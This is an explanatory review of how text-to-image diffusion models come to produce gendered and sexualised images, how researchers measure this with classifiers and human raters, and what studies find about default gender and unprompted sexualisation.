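# Gender and sexualised content in AI-generated images: what comes from users, models and platforms

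## How does a prompt become a picture, and where can gender and sexual content enter?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, known as a prompt. A user types "a photo of a doctor", and within seconds the model returns a realistic image of a person who does not exist. Since 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out with its code and weights open to anyone, such models have spread into commercial services, phone apps and websites where people trade modified versions. Researchers who have counted what appears in the images find women and men in different roles, and women sexualised more often. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about whether responsibility lies with the companies that build the models, the people who type the prompts or the platforms that host the results. They disagree partly because gendered or sexual details can enter a picture at several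 points between the scraping of web pages for training data and the posting of the finished image.

### From noise to picture

Most models whose internals outside researchers can inspect are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion made it popular. *What the DAAM* (2022) divides it into three parts: a text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings; a denoising network, which works on a compressed version of the picture; and an image decoder, which expands that version into pixels. "Latent" refers to the compressed version.

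To train the network, developers take a captioned picture and spoil it with random noise. In the usual notation,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so that little of the picture survives at the last step. The network receives the spoiled picture, the step number and the caption, and has to predict the noise. It can only do that well if it has picked up what pictures with such captions tend to look like. If most training pictures captioned "doctor" show a man in a white coat, then a man in a white coat is the better guess.

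Generation reverses this process. For "a photo of a doctor", the text encoder first produces an embedding of the prompt. The program then fills the compressed canvas with random noise, which it computes from a number called the seed. The denoising network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and this repeats for a few dozen steps. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes how, at each step, a mechanism called cross-attention lets particular words influence particular regions of the canvas. The decoder then turns the cleaned canvas into an image. Newer models replace the original denoising network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but follow the same sequence. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 28 steps.

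One more ingredient matters a good deal for gender. Pictures made this way tend to follow the prompt loosely, and nearly every system corrects for that with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised. During training, the developers blank out a random share of the captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. During generation the network makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

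guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the program uses the prompted prediction as it stands, and above 1 it overshoots in the direction of the text. (Ho and Salimans count from a different zero, so their w is one lower.)

The overshoot reduces variety. In idealised form, guidance makes a picture likely in proportion to p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w, where w is the guidance scale. Suppose that without any prompt half the figures are men, and that a picture of a man fits the word "doctor" twice as well as a picture of a woman. At w = 1 two thirds of the doctors are men. At w = 2 men outnumber women four to one, and at w = 3 eight to one. Real models follow the formula only roughly, and a picture fits a prompt for many reasons besides gender, so the actual numbers will probably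 differ. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found that the majority group's share does tend to grow as users turn guidance up. They split the total skew into a "model bias", present at a reference setting, and a "guidance bias", the further shift when the scale changes. Models that other researchers had corrected for gender drifted again when the scale changed. So the percentage of women in a model's pictures means little unless the study also reports the guidance scale.

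### What the prompt leaves open

A sentence can mention a doctor without describing one, but a photograph of a doctor has to show a face, a build, an apparent age, clothes, a posture and a room. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, call this gap underspecification and note that a prompt rarely says even whether the people in it are wearing clothes. Human readers fill that in from social convention, while a model uses correlations in its training pictures, which may not match the convention. English adds to the problem because it lets a writer mention a boss or a doctor without giving a gender.

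*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) observes that these systems always return an image, even for unrecognised terms. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two ways to handle details the prompt leaves out. Designers can keep the picture as vague as the text, with a figure seen from behind or a stick drawing, or have the system return a set of pictures that covers the plausible readings. A system that returns one realistic portrait at a time can do neither, and what it shows for the unstated features is its default depiction.

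A second attempt at the same prompt can give a different doctor, even with the same network and settings, because a new seed changes the random noise the image starts from. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "a photo of a person". They trained simple classifiers to predict the figure's eventual gender from the activity of each layer. The classifiers did better with the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another (self-attention) than with the layers that bring in the text. They argue that the choice must come from the starting noise, since the prompt contains nothing about gender. In their account, a chance hint of a hairstyle in one region and of lipstick in another reinforce each other until the figure is consistently a woman. They also tested the effect of steering each type of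 layer, and the results support this explanation. The unmodified model scored 0.564 on their measure of imbalance, which for a two-way split corresponds to roughly nine to one. Steering the text layers reduced the score to 0.365, while steering the self-attention layers in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085, which is close to even.

That account explains which doctor appears on a given run, but not why one gender is more likely to appear. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, investigated this using sets of three prompts that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man", with each set generated from the same noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral text embedding was closer to the masculine one (a similarity of 0.931, against 0.909 for the feminine), and a gap remained after denoising (0.798 against 0.770). They conclude that the bias originates in the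 text encoder, but their figures for version 2.0 make that look too strong. There, the gap in the text embeddings had shrunk to 0.002, while the gap after denoising was still 0.023. The comparison is rough because similarities from the two spaces do not share a scale, but the denoising network probably adds some bias of its own. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, reduced gender and racial skew by adjusting only the text embeddings. This shows that changing the embeddings is an effective way to reduce the skew, but does not establish that the skew starts there.

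Wu and colleagues also sorted the objects in each picture by whether the prompt had named them. Named objects mostly appeared at similar rates for women and men. Unnamed objects, such as clothing and background items, appeared at significantly different rates in all their datasets, so gendered content appears mainly in details the user didn't specify.

The model settles these details at different stages. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) began with a neutral prompt, switched to one with an added attribute partway through, and checked whether the attribute still appeared in the final image. Across five models, style and weather were settled early, gender and age around the middle, and accessories later. The researchers had to introduce an unusual pairing, such as a woman as a football player,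 sooner than a usual one. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the unfinished picture. It could identify layout and viewpoint early, but clothing and hair only later. A correction may therefore change a figure's gender but not the default clothing, or the reverse.

### Where content can enter

Put in order, the points of entry look like this. The first three shape the model before any user arrives.

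1. Training images and captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from a subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion web images with their captions, and auditors had found pornography in an earlier LAION set.
2. The text encoder. Early Stable Diffusion versions took theirs from CLIP, a model that learned from web data to score how well a caption fits a picture, so the encoder brings associations from a separate round of training.
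3. Preference tuning. Developers often adjust a finished model towards pictures that people rate highly, sometimes with the help of a reward model that predicts the ratings. Raters' tastes in pictures of women can come along with their taste for sharp focus.
4. The user's prompt, which may ask for a gender or for sexual content outright, or bring either in through the name of a style or genre.
5. Automatic prompt rewriting. Some services expand or alter the prompt before the model receives it, for instance by adding a gender or an ethnicity that the user never mentioned. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) examines what interventions for diversity cost in factual accuracy, and notes that Google paused Gemini's generation of people.
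6. Adapters, small add-on files that teach a complete model (a checkpoint) a particular style, subject or person. Users train them on small collections of pictures that they mostly do not disclose, according to Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*.
7. Output filters, which block or blur a finished picture. A filter removes content, but what it removes changes the mix that users see.
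8. The choice of which images to share. People generate many pictures and post a few, so a gallery records the taste of those who post as well as the habits of the model.

Hutchinson and colleagues identified early that a harmless prompt and a harmless portrait can produce a stereotype when the portrait is the response to that prompt. Filters that check only the text or only the image will miss it.

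Outsiders can see few of these eight points in commercial systems, whose owners disclose little about training data, tuning or rewriting. Some of these systems are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models, and build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, left OpenAI's DALL-E out of their experiments because it contained bias corrections of an unknown kind. Researchers can still count what a closed system produces, as Simonen and colleagues did with over 750,000 Midjourney images, but they cannot trace a result to the stage that caused it. The detailed evidence on causes therefore comes largely from open models, and much of it from versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old.

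### Four questions that often run together

If someone asks a model for a hundred pictures of doctors and fifty show women, the model does well on representation, which is how often women appear. The same model may return only women when asked for a hundred nurses, which is a matter of stereotype, or who appears in what role. Both counts measure perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or a classifier assigns from appearance, because an invented figure has no identity to report. Stereotype also covers how figures look once their gender is fixed. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) puts "a woman" or "a man" in the prompt and measures how often each appears with a shirt or a dress, a difference that counting women and men would miss.

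Sexualisation is also a separate question. The model might show all fifty women doctors dressed for work, or it might present many of them mainly as objects of sexual interest, with or without nudity. The psychological idea behind this is sexual objectification, which Wolfe and colleagues, summarising the literature, define as reducing a person to a body or body parts whose worth lies mainly in the use other people can make of them. In experiments, viewers credit people shown this way with fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions. Girls and women may also learn to look at their own bodies from the outside, which psychologists call self-objectification and associate with risks to mental health.

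The definition concerns how a picture treats a person, which is hard to measure. Wolfe and colleagues used a research database of ten white women, each photographed fully clothed and partly clothed with several facial expressions. The database counts the partly clothed pictures as objectified. This design is well controlled, but it uses clothing as a proxy for how a picture treats the woman in it. A picture of a fully clothed woman that crops out her face could meet the definition, while an anatomical drawing of a naked body might not. Automatic detectors of "not safe for work" images have a similar weakness, because they respond largely to visible skin and sexual acts.

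Establishing whether a picture depicts a real person without consent requires facts from outside the image, because a nude of an invented woman may look as convincing as a nude of somebody's colleague. Copying a likeness is not in itself the offence. Wagner and Cetinic class about 15% of the adapters on CivitAI, a large model-sharing site, as built to reproduce particular individuals, and such a file can produce an ordinary portrait or an intimate one. Likeness and consent were both at issue with the photo editor Lensa, which, as Wolfe and colleagues recount, caused public outrage by sexualising pictures of women and girls, though not of men, without the consent of the users who had supplied them.

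## How are gender bias and sexualisation measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Researchers try to measure representation, stereotyping and sexualisation from the images themselves, but they can't determine consent that way. Because there are thousands of images to review, they usually use another AI model to do the counting. That model also makes mistakes, and several audits have found that it makes more of them on pictures of women.

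### Five measures and what they miss

The simplest measure is the share of figures perceived as female, which doesn't capture how the women look. To calculate it, a researcher generates a few hundred pictures from a neutral prompt and uses a gender classifier to label each figure "female" or "male".

Comparing prompts that differ only in a gender word fills part of that gap. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a template that asks for a full-length photo of a person, with slots for gender, race and one of 35 everyday contexts, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. If only the gender word changes, any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from that word. This method can't show whom the model depicts when a prompt doesn't mention gender. Few people type "female person", so the results also may not apply to ordinary wording.

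The NSFW rate is the share of images that a classifier marks "not safe for work", and it depends heavily on which of the classifier's categories count. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a classifier that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high, and counted everything above neutral. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested one with separate categories for "sexy" and "porn", and counted an image only if its "porn" score passed 0.7. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users, adds up the scores for three sexual categories. The same swimwear photo could raise the rate in one study and not in another, so rates from different studies are not comparable. Some definitions also include non-sexual content, such as violence and hate speech in *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

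Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured exposed skin as a share of the visible person, because clothing can shrink without an image crossing the classifier's line. A segmentation program assigns each pixel of the figure to a category, and then

skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

The measure counts the face only in the denominator, because close-up portraits would otherwise score high. It ignores pose, expression and camera angle, and framing can distort it. For example, a woman in a long sleeveless dress scores higher if the picture stops at her chest. Abdel Magid and colleagues say they do not intend the measure as a moral judgement about skin, and that they are concerned with unequal exposure between groups.

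Human raters can take pose and context into account. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 women and non-binary social media users in the UK and had three of them rate each of 1,200 generated images. One question asked, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether the image contained nudity or was sexualised. Agreement on this question was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters agreed more about skin tone (0.765) and age (0.669), and much less about the figure's socio-economic status (0.234). Dinkar and colleagues describe agreement as high, but that seems too generous for the sexualisation question. The question also combines nudity with sexualisation, so a high score could mean either. The raters saw the prompt with each image, which may have influenced them, and no men took part,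 so the study can't show whether men would judge the images differently.

### Compared with what?

A percentage indicates bias only when compared with another percentage. If a hypothetical model shows a woman in 20% of its pictures of a chef, for example, that figure alone is not enough to tell whether the model is biased.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | The model's 20% is |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 30 points too low |
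| US employment | 26.4% | 6.4 points too low |
| Training pictures of chefs (invented) | 15% | 5 points too high |
| User requests that name a gender (invented) | 35% | 15 points too low |

The employment figure is a real one from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, used in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). Depending on the baseline, the same output is badly skewed, slightly skewed or a modest improvement on its source. The arithmetic is right each time, but each baseline is used to answer a different question.

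*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) counts a model as fair if it produces women and men with equal probability. This even split is an ideal, and a person could reasonably reject it for pictures of an occupation that is far from balanced in life. Employment statistics suit someone who wants pictures to match the world, but that person has to choose a country and a year, and the model's users may live somewhere else. A model that shows 87% of nurses as women matches the US workforce almost exactly but is 37 percentage points away from an even split.

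Comparing a model's output with its training data shows whether the model amplified the bias in that data. User requests are the natural baseline for measuring how far demand explains the output, but they can misrepresent that demand. If a model returns men by default, people who want a man can leave the gender out, while people who want a woman have to specify it. Women then make up a larger share of explicit requests than of the images users want.

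Studies of sexualisation usually use the rate for men as the baseline. A model that sexualised half the women and half the men in its images would show no gap, so a study needs to report both rates as well as the difference between them.

### When the gender classifier is wrong

Teo and colleagues worked out how classifier errors distort a count of women. If p is the true share of women, a the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and b the same for men, then on average

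reported share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The second term is the men the classifier mistakes for women. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only by chance. Teo and colleagues measured the resulting error by having people label about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion and about 9,000 from each of two older face generators. A classifier with roughly 97% accuracy still gave a gender share for one generator that was off by 5% of its true value. For Stable Diffusion, where CLIP did the labelling, the error ranged from 1.5% to 9.1%, depending on the prompt. Some published methods for reducing bias had reported improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, smaller than most of these errors.

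Classifiers can do much worse than that on generated women. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three common face-analysis packages on 13,200 faces from each of two Stable Diffusion versions. On version 2.1 faces generated from prompts that gave only race and gender, DeepFace correctly labelled 99.6% of the men but 51.1% of the women. With those rates, the formula gives 26% women for an evenly split set, so a study using DeepFace would report a heavy male bias that isn't there. FairFace, which correctly labelled 98.9% of the men and 96.8% of the women, would give 49% for the same set.

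Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, and no person checked the faces. Some of the apparent errors could therefore have come from the image generator. But FairFace's labels matched the prompt for nearly all the same women, so most of the mismatches in DeepFace's labels are probably DeepFace's errors.

Someone who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true share:

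p = (reported share − (1 − b)) ÷ (a + b − 1)

For DeepFace, this correction turns the 26% back into 50%. Teo and colleagues used a fuller version that also gives a margin of error, and in one Stable Diffusion test it cut the error from 9.14% to 0.05%. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the images being measured, and results from Doh and colleagues suggest that they often won't, because the rates change with the prompt. In images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised as female 68.7% of the women described as happy in the prompt and 11.3% of those described as unhappy. For Black women with no such adjective, the figure was 32.5%.

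*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) also objects to the labels themselves, calling gender classification from appearance "scientifically flawed" and warning that it invites abuse. Part of this problem does not arise with invented figures, but a classifier with only two gender categories must still label an androgynous figure male or female, and its results leave out non-binary people. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by comparing generated faces with portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender. Their method still assigns every face to the nearest of eight groups, four races by two genders. It also relies on CLIP, as did the Stable Diffusion test by Teo and colleagues. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP to process the prompt, so the classifier may share some of the image generator's associations.

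### False alarms that look like sexualisation

The same arithmetic applies to NSFW rates, where the consequences can be worse because truly sexualised images are usually a small minority. In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and 5% of each are truly sexualised. A classifier catches 90% of those for both genders, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other images of women and 4% of the other images of men.

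Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 AI-generated images of women and 1,000 of men, and 50 in each set are sexualised. Among the women, it catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so it flags 14% in total. Among the men, it also catches 45 but wrongly flags only 38, so it flags 8.3%. Researchers using these counts would report that the image model sexualises women about 1.7 times as often as men, although the true rates are the same. About two thirds of the flagged images of women are false alarms. If the researchers know that the classifier catches 90% of sexualised images in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the other images of women and 4% of those of men, they can correct the estimates. Both (14 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) and (8.3 − 4) ÷ (90 − 4) come to 5%. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

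Leu and colleagues provide the best evidence that such errors occur. They tested three classifiers that researchers and developers have used in practice: NSFW-CNN, a conventional image classifier; CLIP-classifier, which LAION supplied alongside its LAION-5B dataset; and CLIP-distance, the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares an image with 17 undisclosed concepts. They ran each classifier on about 11,000 web photos from Google Conceptual Captions and about 11,600 photos of everyday scenes from MSCOCO. Annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people in both collections. Leu and colleagues treated every photo as safe, so they counted every flag as a false alarm.

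| Classifier | Web photos: women | Web photos: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On 11,685 pictures without people, the three tools flagged 10, 1 and 131 images respectively. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity. Leu and colleagues also mapped which pixels drove the decisions. CLIP-distance reacted to sausages and doughnuts, and CLIP-classifier mostly to faces. In one photo, CLIP-classifier's map centred on a woman's face although a man with far more bare skin stood beside her.

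The audit leaves some doubt about the size of the problem. Web photos come with little vetting, so some of the flagged women may in fact have been shown suggestively, in which case part of the 18.5% reflects correct flags. The much smaller gap on everyday scenes is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. All three classifiers also gave more false alarms for people aged 15 to 29 than for older adults, and because Leu and colleagues report age and gender separately, a difference in age could account for some of the gender gap. They had no suitable set of truly NSFW images, so they could not test whether the classifiers miss more sexualised women or more sexualised men. They also used real photos, while the studies of interest here measure generated images. The direction of the gap does seem solid, because the rate for women was at least as high as for men in all six comparisons, although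 the two were practically equal for CLIP-distance on everyday scenes.

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 artworks that WikiArt tags as female or male nudes. Since all the works are nudes, a gender gap can't simply come from women wearing less. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each. So a gender gap can remain when nudity is roughly constant, but here it was about three percentage points and appeared in two of the three classifiers.

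The set of artworks in the same study has four times as many female nudes as male ones, so about 80% of flagged works would be expected to show a woman by chance. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the artworks, and 93% of those show at least one woman, a figure that looks much more skewed without the 80% baseline.

Riccio and colleagues also show that a low false-alarm rate doesn't prove a classifier is good. Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks because it is more permissive, and it caught only 72% of 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, against about 95% for the other two classifiers. The false-alarm rates also depend on treating all artistic nudity as safe, which some platforms and cultures would reject. Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or disputable labels in five popular NSFW test sets, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe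 (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, judged the NSFW flags that came with LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, to be unreliable.

A before-and-after design avoids part of the difficulty. Abdel Magid and colleagues generate an image, adjust its starting noise to raise its score from a reward model, and record whether the NSFW label changes. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the false alarms cancel out. With the invented rates above, a true rise of ten points would appear as 8 points for women and 8.6 for men, understating the women's rise slightly more than the men's. The false alarms don't cancel out if the adjustment also changes whatever triggers them, for instance by bringing the face closer.

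### Backgrounds and hidden faces

Researchers test classifiers for gender bias on photos labelled by gender, but the photos of women and men differ in more than gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, checked four widely used collections. A program trained to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the photo was right 71% to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. From the background alone, with the person blacked out, it was right 58% to 66% of the time.

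The researchers then made small changes to the pictures that left the person's apparent gender alone, and measured bias again in vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. One score compared how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Slightly blurring the background changed that score by 166% for one model on one image collection. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed the same model's score by 20% on average. These are relative changes, so a large percentage can reflect a small absolute change if the original score was small. Even so, a bias score that changes this much when only the background or objects are altered is a poor guide to how the model treats gender.

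This matters for the NSFW audit because Leu and colleagues took their gender labels from two of the four collections. Their web photos belong to PHASE, the collection in which gender was easiest to predict from objects and backgrounds, and these photos also showed the largest gap in false alarms. Some of that gap may therefore come from where women were photographed and what was around them. But the pixel maps focused on women's faces, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

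For image generators, however, the setting can be part of the stereotype under study. If a model puts women in kitchens and men in offices, removing the setting's influence would remove some of the finding. The setting becomes a problem when a kitchen makes a classifier more likely to label an indistinct figure a woman, because the measurement then relies on the stereotype it is meant to detect.

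Vision-language models are an obvious replacement for fixed classifiers, and *UnsafeBench* (2024), a set of 10,000 labelled real and generated images, already tests three safety classifiers built on them. But these models tend to label indistinct figures as male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away, and a person removed any that showed signs of gender. When asked to describe the scene, three of four models almost never mentioned a gender. When forced to choose between male and female, all four labelled between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. They labelled 72% to 97% of the babysitters male. Nurses were an exception, as three of the models labelled most of them female.

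These images have no right answer, so the results show which gender a model defaults to, not how often it is wrong. That default can still skew counts. If half the people in a set of images are women, a fifth of each gender are seen from behind, and the judge calls everyone seen from behind a man, the reported share of women falls from 50% to 40%. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also found that female associations inside the models often peaked in the middle layers and faded before the answer. Letting the judge answer "can't tell" would avoid much of the miscounting, and the three models that stayed neutral in open descriptions would presumably use that option.

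### What a sound study needs

Researchers can fix much of this by hand-labelling a sample of their own images, separately for each gender, since error rates measured on another dataset's photos don't transfer. About 400 safe images per gender are enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 4%. Measuring the catch rate takes more work because, if 5% of the images are truly sexualised, someone has to check 8,000 to find 400.

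Checking mainly flagged images can make a detector seem to miss far fewer NSFW images than it does. *DiffusionDB* tested its detector on 5,000 hand-labelled images, with flagged ones deliberately over-represented, and the detector seemed to catch 97% of the NSFW images. Adjusting for the sampling lowered that figure to 30%, because each miss among the unflagged images stood for many more in the full collection. Fewer than a third of the images the detector flagged were NSFW.

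The raters should include both men and women, and they should rate nudity and sexualisation separately, without seeing the prompt. Their ratings provide a third measure alongside the NSFW rate and skin exposure. A gap that appears in all three is much harder to attribute to one classifier's bias against women's faces. If the researchers also publish the error rates for each gender and state which baseline they chose, readers can redo the comparison with a different one.

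## What do models show when the prompt leaves gender or sexual content open?

When a prompt says "a person" without specifying gender, image models tend to show a man, unless the rest of the prompt suggests a stereotypically feminine scene. There is a lot of evidence for this, and it is fairly consistent. There is less evidence on whether models also sexualise women when users don't ask for it, and two recent studies seem to disagree.

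### Who appears when the prompt says "a person"

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 prompts that mention no gender, covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 settings, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt had five wordings, with "a person" replaced by phrases such as "someone" or "a colleague". They generated 3.2 million pictures, 40 per wording on each of five open models released in 2024 (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion).

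A detection program cropped out each figure so that the background could not affect the label, and a vision-language model then labelled the figure female, male or unclear. The "unclear" option was included because such models tend to label indistinct figures male without it. In a check, the model's labels matched human ones almost perfectly. The researchers dropped pictures with no identifiable woman or man and pictures that showed both, then calculated the female share for each prompt from the remaining 2,293,295.

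The table gives some of the most one-sided groups of prompts, averaged over the five models.

| Prompts about | Highest female shares | Lowest female shares |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, gaming 9% |
| Settings | Schools 68%, childcare 60%, shops 55% | Car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7%, shipping 10% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77%, furniture 64% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
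| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90%, social work 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Occupations, which most earlier studies relied on, are an extreme case. Most occupation prompts produced almost only men, and a few produced almost only women. Objects were much more balanced, with female shares clustering around 40%. Settings were heavily male, and even schools, at 68% female, fell short of the 70% threshold Girrbach and colleagues use to call a group female-dominated.

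Stereotypes can explain the builders and the nurses, but they explain less well why only 13% of the people watching television were women. Girrbach and colleagues cite research in which young men spent more time watching television than young women, but that difference is unlikely to account for a ratio of nearly seven men to every woman. The models seem to default to a man here because nothing in the prompt points to a woman.

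Images of housework were similarly unbalanced. Women made up 68% of the people doing laundry, 66% of those washing dishes and 65% of those making beds, but only 5% of those doing jobs outside the house. They made up 24% of the people in activities to do with money, including worrying about it, and 34% of those doing ordinary work. The models showed more women than men teaching (63% women) and writing (59%).

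The figures leave out pictures with both women and men, which probably makes parties and classrooms look more one-sided than they are. The figures also rest only on English prompts and on activities that came from workers in the United States. The five models gave similar results overall, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the faster version of Flux put more men into the household scenes. Girrbach and colleagues found no sign that larger models were less biased than smaller ones.

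Older versions of Stable Diffusion had the same default. Wu and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man" and compared the finished pictures. In versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the "person" picture was closer to the "man" picture than to the "woman" picture on all six measures of similarity. The objects in the pictures followed the same pattern in all 15 combinations of model version and prompt collection. The paper's summary, "person = man", overstates the result. In version 2.1, for example, the "person" picture's CLIP similarity was 0.820 to the "man" picture and 0.805 to the "woman" picture. The result also partly repeats the head count, because if most "person" pictures show men, they will on average look more like pictures of men. The findings on objects add to the head count by showing that the default extends beyond the figure itself.

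*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compared 50 pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that the model's default "person" was skewed by race and region as well as gender. Pictures of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to pictures of men, 0.59 to pictures of women and 0.41 to pictures of people "of nonbinary gender". They were also much closer to pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than to those of people from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41).

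### Sexualisation that nobody asked for

When Girrbach and colleagues used prompts about objects to ask for a person and an item of underwear or swimwear, 83% of the pictures showed women. This hints at a link between the gender of the people shown and how much they wear. But those prompts named the clothing, so the result doesn't show how models dress people when the prompt leaves clothing open.

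Dinkar and colleagues studied this through beauty standards. They wrote 1,496 prompts, each describing a feature of a man, a woman or a non-binary person, such as the eyes, hair or build, in flattering, unflattering or neutral terms. "Neutral" means something different here than in the studies above, because it refers only to the adjective and every prompt states a gender. Two image models produced 5,984 pictures, half directly from these prompts and half from longer versions written by a language model. The human raters, all women or non-binary people, saw 1,200 of the pictures.

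The main result is that 22% of the pictures "contained explicit content" despite training described as safe for work. The 22% is the share of ratings in the upper half of the six-point scale, and "explicit" is too strong a word because the question covered sexualisation as well as nudity. About 56% of the ratings were at the safest point on the scale. Some of the prompts also describe skin or body shape, which is a reason to show more of the body, so not all of the 22% was unprompted.

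Only one of the two models, Freepik's F-Lite, was described as safe-for-work. Its developers trained it on 80 million pictures labelled "safe". The other was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the 22% figure combines both models. The raters scored the two about the same, which suggests that a model trained only on pictures labelled safe is not noticeably tamer than a mainstream one, at least by these raters' standards. This doesn't show that filtering training data is useless, because the developers of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 models also report using NSFW classifiers on their data.

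In Dinkar and colleagues' study, women were no more sexualised than men when both were described with a neutral adjective, with a negligible difference of 0.045 points. The researchers had expected pictures of women and non-binary people to be more sexualised than pictures of men. By their reading, women with neutral descriptions scored lower than five of the other eight groups. They scored nearly half a point lower than women with unflattering descriptions and 0.62 points lower than men with flattering ones.

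Dinkar and colleagues conclude that unflattering descriptions make pictures more sexualised "regardless of gender". Their comparisons support this for women and men, with gaps of 0.47 and 0.44 points, but not for non-binary people, whose ratings differed by 0.01 between neutral and unflattering descriptions. Flattering descriptions of men also raised the ratings by more than half a point, so ugliness alone can't explain the higher ratings.

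The direction of all these differences should also be treated with caution, because the paper reports the gaps between groups but not the groups' average ratings. The comparisons were made with statsmodels, a Python package that normally subtracts the first group in each pair from the second. Dinkar and colleagues read the gaps as the first group minus the second. If they left the package's convention unchanged, women with neutral descriptions were among the most sexualised groups. Their other results don't settle which reading is right, since some look more plausible in one direction and some in the other. Publishing the nine averages would resolve this. Women and men with neutral descriptions were rated nearly equally on either reading.

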